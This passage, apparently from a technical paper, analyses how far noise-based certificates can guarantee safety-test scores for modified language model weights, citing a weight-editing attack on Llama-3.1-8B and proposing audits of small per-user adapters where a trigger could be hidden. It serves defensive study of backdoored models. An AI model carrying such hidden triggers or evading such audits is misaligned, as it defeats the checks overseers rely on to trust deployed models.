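where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This holds for every direction, including the worst one. The reason is that the noise blurs both models. If d is small compared with σ, the two blurred clouds of models mostly overlap, so no test can distinguish them well.

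| Distance moved | Guaranteed score if p = 90% | Guaranteed score if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 78% | 97% |
| σ | 61% | 91% |
| 2σ | 24% | 63% |
| 3σ | 4% | 25% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues showed that p is at least 90% at σ = 0.003. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a total distance of about 0.01. The one-pass attack on Llama-3.1-8B changed 224 matrices by 0.20 each on average, for a total distance of at least 3. To guarantee even a 50% score at that distance, σ would have to be about 2.3, which is over 100 times the size of a typical weight. Noise that large would destroy the model.

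The guarantee is so weak because the model has so many weights. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of n weights has a total length of about σ√n, but the guarantee covers only a chosen change of length about σ. With 7.6 billion weights, the noise is about 87,000 times as long as that change.

For very small adapters, this gap nearly disappears. In the personal adapters of Sui and colleagues, only eight numbers differ from one user to the next, and √8 is about 2.8. If the shared part were public, an auditor could add noise to the eight numbers, publicly run an ordinary safety test and find p. Each user could then prove in zero knowledge that their own eight numbers were within a distance σ of the tested point, which takes only a few multiplications. If p were 99%, every such user's model would be guaranteed to score at least 91% on the same test, provided that the phone added the same noise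 when running it. Nobody appears to have tried this. The guarantee would not cover requests outside the test, but the auditor could openly search the shared part for triggers, and an owner could hide a trigger only in the eight numbers.
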